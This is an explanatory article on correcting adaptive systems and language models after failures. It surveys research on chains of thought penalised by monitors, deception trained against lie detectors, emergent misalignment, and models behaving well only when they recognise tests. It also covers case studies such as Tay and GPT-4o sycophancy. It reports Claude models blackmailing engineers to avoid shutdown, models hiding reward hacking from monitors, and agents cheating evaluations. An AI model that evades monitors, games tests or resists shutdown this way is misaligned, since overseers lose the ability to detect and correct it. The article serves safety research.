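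Newer methods often use two copies of the network. One copy, the student, learns from the predictions of the other, the teacher. The teacher changes slowly:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that this delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. After n updates, the original weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students and passes their mistakes on to the next student.

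The researchers froze the teacher at its original weights instead. In one experiment, a network that scored 18.0% without adaptation scored 27.3% with the moving teacher and 28.8% with the frozen one. When they repeated the same sequence of images 20 times, the student's score fell to 7.9% with the moving teacher and rose to 31.3% with the frozen one. Freezing the teacher can also lower the student's score. CoTTA, an established method, averaged 52.8% on the repeated sequence with its moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one.

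RDumb remained hard to beat in this comparison. With batches of 64 images, it had the highest average across five long tests, 53.3%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. With batches of 10, it averaged 46.2%, lower than the 48.8% of the best method with a frozen teacher.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) improved on the fixed schedule. A collapsing network tends to give the same few answers to every input, so the method measures how concentrated the predictions in each batch are. If the concentration rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and the larger the excess, the more layers it resets. It then partly restores useful weights that the reset erased.

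The new method was tested with ROID, a more recent adaptation method, on the streams that Press and colleagues designed. On the hard stream, ROID alone scored 12.5%, fixed resets raised this to 15.4%, and the new method raised it to 22.2%. On the easy and medium streams, fixed resets made ROID slightly worse, while the new method improved it. The new method kept its advantage on the hard stream when the disturbances varied unpredictably in length.

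Lim and colleagues also found that more false alarms could help. When they made the trigger more sensitive, the method reset more networks that were adapting correctly, but accuracy improved. A partial reset interrupts biased updates and barely sets back a network that adapts quickly, whereas a false alarm that shuts down a whole service is disruptive.

Resetting a network after a violation can only restore what the original network could do. If an operator had retrained the network to stop a violation, a reset to the weights from before the retraining would bring the violation back. The safe target is the latest checkpoint that has passed its tests. Resets also leave many errors uncorrected. The network that scored 22.2% on the hard stream was still wrong about nearly four images in five.

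In more than 750 evaluations under time limits, *Tempora* (2026) found that methods' rankings without time limits did not predict their rankings with them. For medical scans, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that results depend heavily on settings such as the size and number of updates. Performance also varied between centres, and hospitals can't test which settings work without labels.

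### Whether unlabelled data can show that an update will help

A self-updating system might avoid harmful updates by predicting which ones will help. Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that unlabelled data is sometimes not enough to make this prediction. Two situations can produce identical unlabelled data even though updating helps in one and hurts in the other. In one of their examples, updating cuts the error rate from 56% to 25% in the first situation and raises it from 21% to 53% in the second. If both situations are equally likely, any rule that uses only the unlabelled data will choose wrongly at least half the time.

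The messaging service could face a similar problem if the average score of its posts rises. A change in slang may have raised every score, in which case the service should raise its threshold to match. But if the average rose because there are more threats, raising the threshold would let more of them through. Jhawar and Wang prove, for two bell curves, that moving the threshold to follow the average helps if both curves have shifted but does harm if only the proportions of the two classes have changed.

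In this example, the full distribution of scores might distinguish the two causes, even though the average doesn't. A small labelled sample would do so more directly. Jhawar and Wang also found cases in which the same images needed different methods when they arrived in a different order, so a summary that leaves out order would not show the difference.

Even if the curves really have shifted, the system has to estimate the shift from n examples, and the estimate is less accurate when the batch is small. For curves centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, moving the threshold helps only if the shift is larger than about √5/√n, which is 0.28 for a batch of 64 and 0.71 for a batch of 10. With a smaller shift, the error in the estimate does more harm than leaving the threshold alone.

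### Forgetting and regressions

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a network's loss of earlier abilities when it trains on new data. The weights that supported an old task change to suit the new one, and nothing in the new data corrects the loss. The loss can be obvious, as when a network fails at a whole task, but a network can also forget while its average accuracy rises.

Accuracy alone can't show how many cases an update broke. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the update may have corrected 5% of cases and broken none, or corrected 12% and broken 7%. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called the broken cases *negative flips* and their share of all cases the *negative flip rate*. To reduce negative flips, they trained the new network to stay close to the old one, with extra weight on examples that the old one got right.

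Sójka and colleagues measured negative flips during test-time adaptation. The rate rose over time in most experiments with moving teachers and stayed steady with frozen ones. CoTTA had the best average accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, but each repetition broke more cases that the original network had handled correctly. A version with a slower-moving teacher outperformed the frozen teacher over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100.

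One way to reduce forgetting is to protect the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. The method that Lim and colleagues use adds this penalty to the loss:

λ × Σ importance × (weight − saved weight)²

Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have each moved by 0.1. The penalty adds 0.1 to the loss for a weight with importance 10 but only 0.001 for one with importance 0.1, so training mostly changes the less important weight. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on the hard stream from 21.4% to 20.2%, whereas replacing partial resets with full ones lowered it to 16.0%. The penalty could hinder a repair, because a weight that is important for old abilities may also contribute to a violation.

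### Language models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a language model write its own training data. Given a passage, the model writes notes on what follows from it and then fine-tunes on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that lead to better answers after the update.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It answered 33.5% correctly after fine-tuning on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL, slightly more than with notes written by GPT‑4.1, a much stronger model. But when it learned a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. The training rewarded correct answers about the new passage and did not penalise forgetting earlier passages.

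SEAL also needed questions with known answers to judge whether an update had helped. An operator can supply these for a passage of text, but a live system that has just broken a rule may have only the triggering input and a disputed label. Adding questions about earlier passages to the reward would discourage forgetting, but each candidate update would then take longer to test.

### What happens when people control the inputs

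People who control some of the live inputs to a self-updating network can influence how it changes. In Tent, all the inputs in a batch affect the same means, standard deviations and weight update, so one person's inputs can change the answers that other people get. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that a small number of malicious inputs could make an adapting network misclassify other, untampered inputs. People can also influence a system that learns from user reports by submitting false ones.

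Resets limit how long an attacker's influence lasts, but the attacker can start again after each one. Checks for unusual inputs may help, although an updater that rejects all of them can't adapt to real changes. Requiring a person to approve each update gives the operator a chance to notice the manipulation, but it sacrifices the speed that made automatic updates attractive.

The disturbances in the long image streams follow a program, and the photographs don't change in response to the network's answers, unlike the spelling of threats on the messaging service. The clinical simulations do let predictions affect later data, but they represent the doctors' reactions with a fixed probability or a simple formula. Real doctors might lose trust in the model after one memorable mistake, or rely on it more as their workload grows.

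Laboratory tests also avoid the wait for labels. Researchers already have the correct answers for the images, and the clinical simulations had each year's outcomes before the next update. The median "rude" label on Bluesky took 8.4 days to arrive. With that delay, a system that updated every hour would go through about 200 versions before an error was labeled, and the operator would have to test whether the current version still made it.

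## Experiments that train language models against misbehaviour they were caught in

When a robot drives too close to an obstacle, engineers can measure the violation in metres, but a monitor often detects only signs of a language model deceiving a user or cheating on a programming task. These signs include false statements and suspicious reasoning. Training that penalises them may remove the misbehaviour or only the signs, and a monitor that checks only for those signs can't distinguish the two outcomes.

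Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a reinforcement learning agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Both habits earn the same score in those levels, so they can be told apart only in a level where the coin is somewhere else. A test of a retrained language model likewise needs situations that differ from the ones it trained on.

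### Penalties on the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A developer who finds plans to cheat in this reasoning might penalise those plans during training to stop *reward hacking*, which means earning a high training score in ways the designers did not intend.

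Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.6 points on average, cheating earns 1, and the training program subtracts 0.5 whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat. Cheating then earns 0.5 if the monitor finds the plan, which is less than an honest attempt earns. If the monitor misses the plan, cheating still earns 1, so hidden cheating remains the highest-scoring option.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried a penalty of this kind in 2025. According to Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the chain of thought changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Yan and Hewitt's *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites four other studies in which pressure from a monitor made the reasoning less informative.

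Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative either. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models with 20 to 120 billion weights on three tasks, using a correct reward for one copy of each model and a flawed reward for another. Neither reward depended on the chain of thought. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, and the model earned the flawed reward by exceeding it. In the second, the model scored pairs of answers that people had liked equally, and it earned the flawed reward by preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model earned the flawed reward by writing programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

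The models with the flawed reward hacked it in 87% of cases on average, while the copies with the correct reward met the same definition of hacking in 5%. A second language model, which read the prompt and the reasoning but not the answer, caught only 18% of the hacks. In much of the reasoning, the models discussed how to follow the instruction that they then broke in the answer.

One of the study's measures of monitorability is

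(share of the flawed-reward model's cases flagged) × (share of the correct-reward model's cases not flagged)

The average score was 0.17, and the highest for any model and task was 0.34. A monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The low scores came mainly from missed hacks rather than false alarms.

Yan and Hewitt also found a remedy that developers can use without knowing what is wrong with the reward. They showed a language model outputs that had earned high and low rewards, asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added the description to the training prompts. The model being trained began to mention the reward openly in its reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. In the programming task, one chain of thought included "We need to produce buggy solution". The remedy makes cheating easier to find, but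 the developer still has to correct the flawed reward.

These rewards paid for the opposite of what the prompt requested. Real training rewards usually contain smaller errors, which may affect the reasoning less.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had exposed chains of thought to some of the *graders* it used in reinforcement learning. A grader is a language model that scores another model's output, and the score affects the reward. OpenAI found the exposure with a program it had built to search past training runs for such cases. It concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial.

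Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, assessed that conclusion in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's evidence was that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT‑5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score. It didn't repeat the training for GPT‑5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

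The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the discovery raised. The remaining concern was about rare statements. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader lowered the reward each time, the penalty would affect 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review prints a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

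Such a small share could matter because the training runs are so large. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differed, so the comparison of graders could not rule out that access changed 1% of the scores. If the whole run had ten trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, 1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion gives 1.5 billion affected tokens. The reviewer thought this was plausibly more than the total training in most research on how quickly monitorability declines.

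OpenAI had also deliberately trained models on their reasoning, and various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, did not change. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had tested, but thought rare admissions might change at a different speed. The reviewer estimated a chance of around 3% that the accident taught the models to leave out misaligned goals or similar warnings. Even then, a monitor would probably detect a model planning a harmful action, but the developers would have lost evidence about its goals.

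Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues mainly that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding an earlier, smaller error that had already affected Opus 4.6.

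A ban on grading a model's reasoning would not remove every risk. The review of OpenAI's analysis warns that a model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit uninformative reasoning. It also warns that rewarding outputs can affect the reasoning, as Yan and Hewitt found.

### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave tested when training a language model with a monitor produces honesty and when it produces hidden deception. Their monitor was a lie detector based on the model's internal signals rather than its written reasoning. They built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted information the model had been given. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples and then used it to help label the rest.

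The labelling scheme gave an answer these values:

- 2 for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught

If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a random lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. This is less than the truth's value of 1 whenever t is above one third. At a detection rate of 70%, a random lie is worth −0.1, so honesty looks like a much better policy.

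The results were much worse than this average suggests. Cundy and Gleave trained a model with 8 billion weights using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. Training therefore favoured the lies that scored 2 over other lies. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. With a detector that caught 95%, 8% of the answers in one test were lies.

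The training method made a large difference. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs instead of answers it generates itself, so the model has less opportunity to discover which lies the detector misses. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, but Cundy and Gleave note that it tends to be less effective for ordinary training.

GRPO became safer when the researchers penalised the model for moving away from an earlier, more honest version of itself:

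total = reward − β × (distance from the earlier model's outputs)

With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of the answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. The penalty mattered less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. The penalty resembles the limits that control engineers put on an adaptive controller's parameters, and both depend on a trustworthy starting point.

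Raising the detection rate from 68% to 91% also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. If 1 answer in 100 were a lie, about half of all alarms at the higher setting would be false, compared with 13% at the lower one. Every alarm in this scheme goes to an expensive expert reviewer, so an operator would be tempted to use the lower setting, which produced dishonest models.

The model had already been through ordinary honesty training, and the detector was trained and used on the same kind of question. Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the result applies to much larger models. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

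### Fixes that leave the failure in one context

A caught failure can also survive because the fix never reaches the context in which the model learned it. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when a language model trains on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, and then misbehaves in unrelated ways. It may lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several proposed fixes on OpenAI's GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1. They asked each model the standard questions for this problem and then asked them again in a form that resembled the bad training data:

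| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers, standard form | Misaligned answers, form resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% harmless recipes | GPT‑4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT‑4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless chats | GPT‑4o | Close to zero | 0.41% |
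| Say in training that the insecure code is for teaching | GPT‑4.1 | Close to zero | 7.1% |

The cues were harmless. For the insecure code, asking the model to format its answer as a piece of text in Python was enough to produce misaligned answers. For the recipes, a question about boredom on a fishing trip produced misaligned answers, but the same question about a road trip produced none.

Further training on harmless chats worked much better than mixing them in from the start. The remaining failure rate was 0.41%, which is low but about ten times the rate in the standard test. An operator who ran only the standard test would have approved all four models.

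The last row of the table resembles a method called *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour appear permitted. After training, the developer removes the instruction, hoping the behaviour will disappear too. Dubiński and colleagues found that restoring the instruction could trigger misaligned answers. They trained GPT‑4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. When they restored it, 21.6% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT‑4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, similar and opposite instructions did not trigger misaligned answers.

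Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company found that the technique substantially reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning. They also found that a model could remain misaligned in some contexts after further safety training.

### Training on the caught case or on the reasons

Anthropic found a gap of this kind between chat and agent tasks. In fictional scenarios where its Claude 4 models acted as *agents*, meaning that they could take actions with software tools, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the team added tool descriptions to the existing safety conversations, this kind of misbehaviour fell substantially,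 even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

The team also tried training Claude Sonnet 4 directly on cases like the ones it had failed. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept the transcripts in which it behaved well. The measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

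| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with good behaviour and ethical reasons for it | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

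Training on ten thousand examples of the right action removed less than a third of the failures, but adding an explanation of why the action was right removed most of them. The explanations were in the answers because the team had switched off the separate chain of thought.

Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios, was a real example. Its rate of blackmail was near zero, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

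The advice data generalised better. In these data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples look quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered more than the topic. A Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

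A third approach used documents instead of conversations. In one experiment, training on texts about those principles and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for a model similar to its o4‑mini, the effects of training on documents about well-behaved AIs did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and any of these differences may explain the disagreement.

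### When the model recognises the test

A lower rate of misbehaviour can also come from a model that has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of the tests, the measured rate is

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

If further training raises the share of recognised tests to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. The training appears to have removed more than half of the misbehaviour, but the model still misbehaves 20% of the time in real use.

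Training on near copies of a test is especially likely to teach a model to behave well only when it recognises the test, because the model learns what the test looks like along with the right answer. An operator can check for this by measuring misbehaviour separately in tests the model recognised and tests it did not. The operator would naturally look for signs of recognition in the chain of thought, so training that makes the reasoning less informative also weakens this check.

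Researchers can avoid testing a model on scenarios it has read about. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose main training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. A model can still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

### Rewarding good conduct across many situations

Developers can also reward good behaviour in general, without targeting the failure they caught. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried this at OpenAI. They wrote scoring rules for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction, and generated conversations in twelve fields such as health, law and engineering. In one example, a user preparing an article about turmeric asks whether a study the model cited earlier exists. The model earns points for retracting the claim and not inventing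 another citation.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The researchers then ran 53 evaluations that other people or teams had built independently, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 evaluations and declined by a statistically significant amount on three.

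A large and varied set of tests is important in these experiments because a model's success on one test predicts little about its success on another. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked that the gains did not come merely from overlap between the training and the tests. They trained another model with new data only about health, and it improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in programming. The multi-field model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the new data did not train good behaviour with tools. That test came from Schoen and colleagues' 2025 study of *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

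The improvement also survived some attempts to undo it. The researchers trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the one trained on the new data kept more of its good behaviour on other tests. They had not yet isolated the cause of this resistance.

### An automated search for fixes

The most favourable evidence on correcting failures after they are caught comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten known failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The models being corrected were small, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

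The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. For fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0, so a method could not succeed by improving two benchmarks without improving the third. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

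All ten failures became less common. Chen and colleagues tested whether the fixes generalised in three ways:

- They used another benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw. The best method for each failure beat the original model in all ten cases.
- They applied a selected method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained.
- They audited the models with Petri, a program that simulates scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models did better for almost every failure and length.

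The audit is the strongest of these tests because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to evaluate with the other two. In a separate comparison, agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find a fix that generalised.

The automated methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents because, unlike the researchers, they could revise their methods after each result. The winning score was also the highest of about 150, so luck raised it somewhat.

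A monitor confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those cases. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 generated training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples brought that version's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. The search for training methods rejected any that made the model better at recognising tests, more likely to refuse harmless requests, or significantly worse on another of the ten failures. Because the search optimised for the same audit that measured its success, this result is weaker evidence about generalisation than the tests on the small models.

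Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their method also works only on failures that people already know how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research is less reliable when people can't easily judge the results. Even if the AI agents aren't trying to cheat, their work could contain systematic errors that both people and other agents miss, leaving developers confident in a model they had failed to correct.

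### What distinguished the successful training signals

The successes and failures differ first in which behaviour earned the most reward. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie always earned more than the truth, so training produced honest models only when something made undetected lies hard for the model to find. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct directly. A grader can still make mistakes, but their scoring rules did not reward undetected misbehaviour more than good conduct.

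More varied training also helped, though variety alone was not enough. Fixes generalised when training used several benchmarks but not when it used one, and advice about many dilemmas worked better than a much larger set of near copies of the case in which the model was caught. The mixture of insecure code and harmless chat was also varied, but the harmless examples came from a different context than the code. Nothing in the training showed the model that insecure code was wrong, which probably explains why it still misbehaved when a prompt resembled a programming task.

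An operator who has caught a failure should therefore include its original context in the training data, without relying on copies of that context, and should have the answers explain why the behaviour is right. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to detect whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. Yan and Hewitt's results suggest that the chain of thought may not be enough to detect this, even if no one has penalised it.

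## Deployed systems that learned from live use

Researchers in the experiments usually had the correct answers and could repeat a test, but operators of deployed systems often lack both advantages. Engineers used live behaviour to change a system, or were widely believed to have done so, in four cases: an aircraft controller, a chatbot, an update to ChatGPT and a pair of programming tools. The systems changed at very different speeds. The aircraft controller adjusted itself continuously in flight, the programming tools can receive new weights every few hours, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year.

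### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three planes, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It adjusted only a few gains, the strengths of its corrections in pitch, roll and yaw, and was not a neural network.

The controller used its own output as the signal. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that a high gain gave the best performance, but too high a gain would make the plane oscillate. The MH-96 therefore kept the gain as high as it could without causing instability. It isolated swings in its output at about one every two seconds, where the first signs of instability were likely to appear, and calculated

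y = size of the swings − allowed size

The controller lowered the gain when y, the size of the swings minus the allowed size, was positive, and raised it otherwise. With an allowed size of 1, for example, swings of 0.4 would give y = −0.6 and the gain would rise, while swings of 1.5 would give y = 0.5 and the gain would fall.

On most flights this worked well. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the two planes with fixed gains, or higher, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed most. On 15 November 1967, however, Major Michael Adams lost control of the plane and died. Dydek and colleagues give this order of events, which they reconstructed largely from his radio exchanges with ground control:

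| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 km, climbing | An electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and Adams switched to backups |
| 26 to 81 km | Adams rocked the wings as planned, but too far, and the plane's heading began to drift |
| 81 km, the peak | The plane pointed 15° to the right |
| Descending | The plane turned at right angles to its path and entered a spin at Mach 5, five times the speed of sound |
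| 36 km | Adams recovered from the spin, but the plane was upside down in a dive at Mach 4.7 |
| Below 36 km | The MH-96 began a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that keeps repeating instead of dying away |
| About 20 km | The plane broke apart |

The electrical fault came first, starting in an experiment the plane was carrying and spreading to the guidance and control systems, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) found that failures in the electrical, control and instrument systems had also affected Adams's decisions, and they criticised the design of the interface between pilot and plane. The original accident board thought Adams had misread his instruments and might have had vertigo. His disorientation would help explain why he let the heading drift.

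The adaptive system did its clearest damage after Adams had recovered from the spin, when its limit cycle prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The plane was losing about 49 kilometres of height a minute, so it broke up roughly 20 seconds later. NASA (2015) describes the limit cycle as one of several faults that engineers had considered benign in isolation but that were fatal in combination.

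Dydek and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the controller could also have contributed earlier. They reconstructed the MH-96 and removed 80% of the effectiveness of the right wing's control surface 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated plane drifted by about 15°, went into a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle. Dydek's 2007 thesis, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, reports that the plane followed its planned course fairly well for about two minutes after the fault, so a monitor that checked only the course would have raised no alarm in that time.

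In the simulation, a simple program stood in for the pilot. It could not become disoriented, but it also could not use the techniques Adams used to stop the spin. When the researchers replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller designed to allow for damaged and limited control surfaces, the simulated plane completed its flight. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation cannot support that conclusion, because they chose the fault themselves, and a loss of 80% is much worse than the slight degradation in their own reconstruction. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), says more cautiously that the interaction between plane and controller might have led to the crash.

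The accident destroyed the X-15-3, the only plane with the MH-96 adaptive controller, so there was nothing left to roll back or retrain. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive control system. NASA still borrowed ideas from the MH-96 later for its Space Launch System rocket.

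### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. If Tay learned from live use, it learned from the messages users sent it. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, within hours Tay was repeating racist and political remarks and then producing its own.

People often cite Tay as a network that learned bigotry from its users in a day, and there is some evidence for this. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website promised "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had expected the AI to get better through more interaction. Ethics Unwrapped, a series of case studies from the University of Texas, quotes his statement.

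A chatbot can become more personal by storing facts about a user, and a company can improve one by collecting conversations and retraining it months later, so neither kind of change would show that Tay's weights changed while it was online. Many of the offensive posts required no learning, because Tay would repeat a phrase if a user asked it to. Its own offensive remarks are harder to explain, but a network with fixed weights can also produce them if the preceding messages are offensive. Lee's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016) blames a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but doesn't explain what the vulnerability was.

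The right fix for Tay depends on which explanation is correct. If its weights had changed, Microsoft could have restored an earlier checkpoint, although users could then have corrupted it again. If users were exploiting the repeat function, the earlier checkpoint would have had the same flaw, so Microsoft would have needed to remove the function or filter what it repeated.

Before releasing Tay, Microsoft tested it with different groups of users and built filters. When Tay posted offensive messages, Microsoft began deleting the worst of them, then took Tay offline less than 16 hours after its release. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 6,000 posts an hour. If each took 30 seconds to check, Microsoft would have needed 50 reviewers working at once, so halting the whole system was much more practical than removing posts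 individually.

### The GPT‑4o update

OpenAI trained each update to GPT‑4o separately, and people decided whether to release it. The model's weights did not change automatically while people used it. To make an update, OpenAI trained a base model on good example answers, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI chose how much each signal counted.

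The April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the ratings, together with newer data and changes to the model's use of memory, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Changes can do harm together even if each passes its own test. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one. One change raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.3 points, and another raises it by 0.2. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training pushes the model towards it. OpenAI has not published the real values, and it presented its explanation as an early assessment. It had seen memory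 make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- None of the evaluations for deciding on a release measured flattery, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk for some time.
- The safety evaluations that could block a release looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
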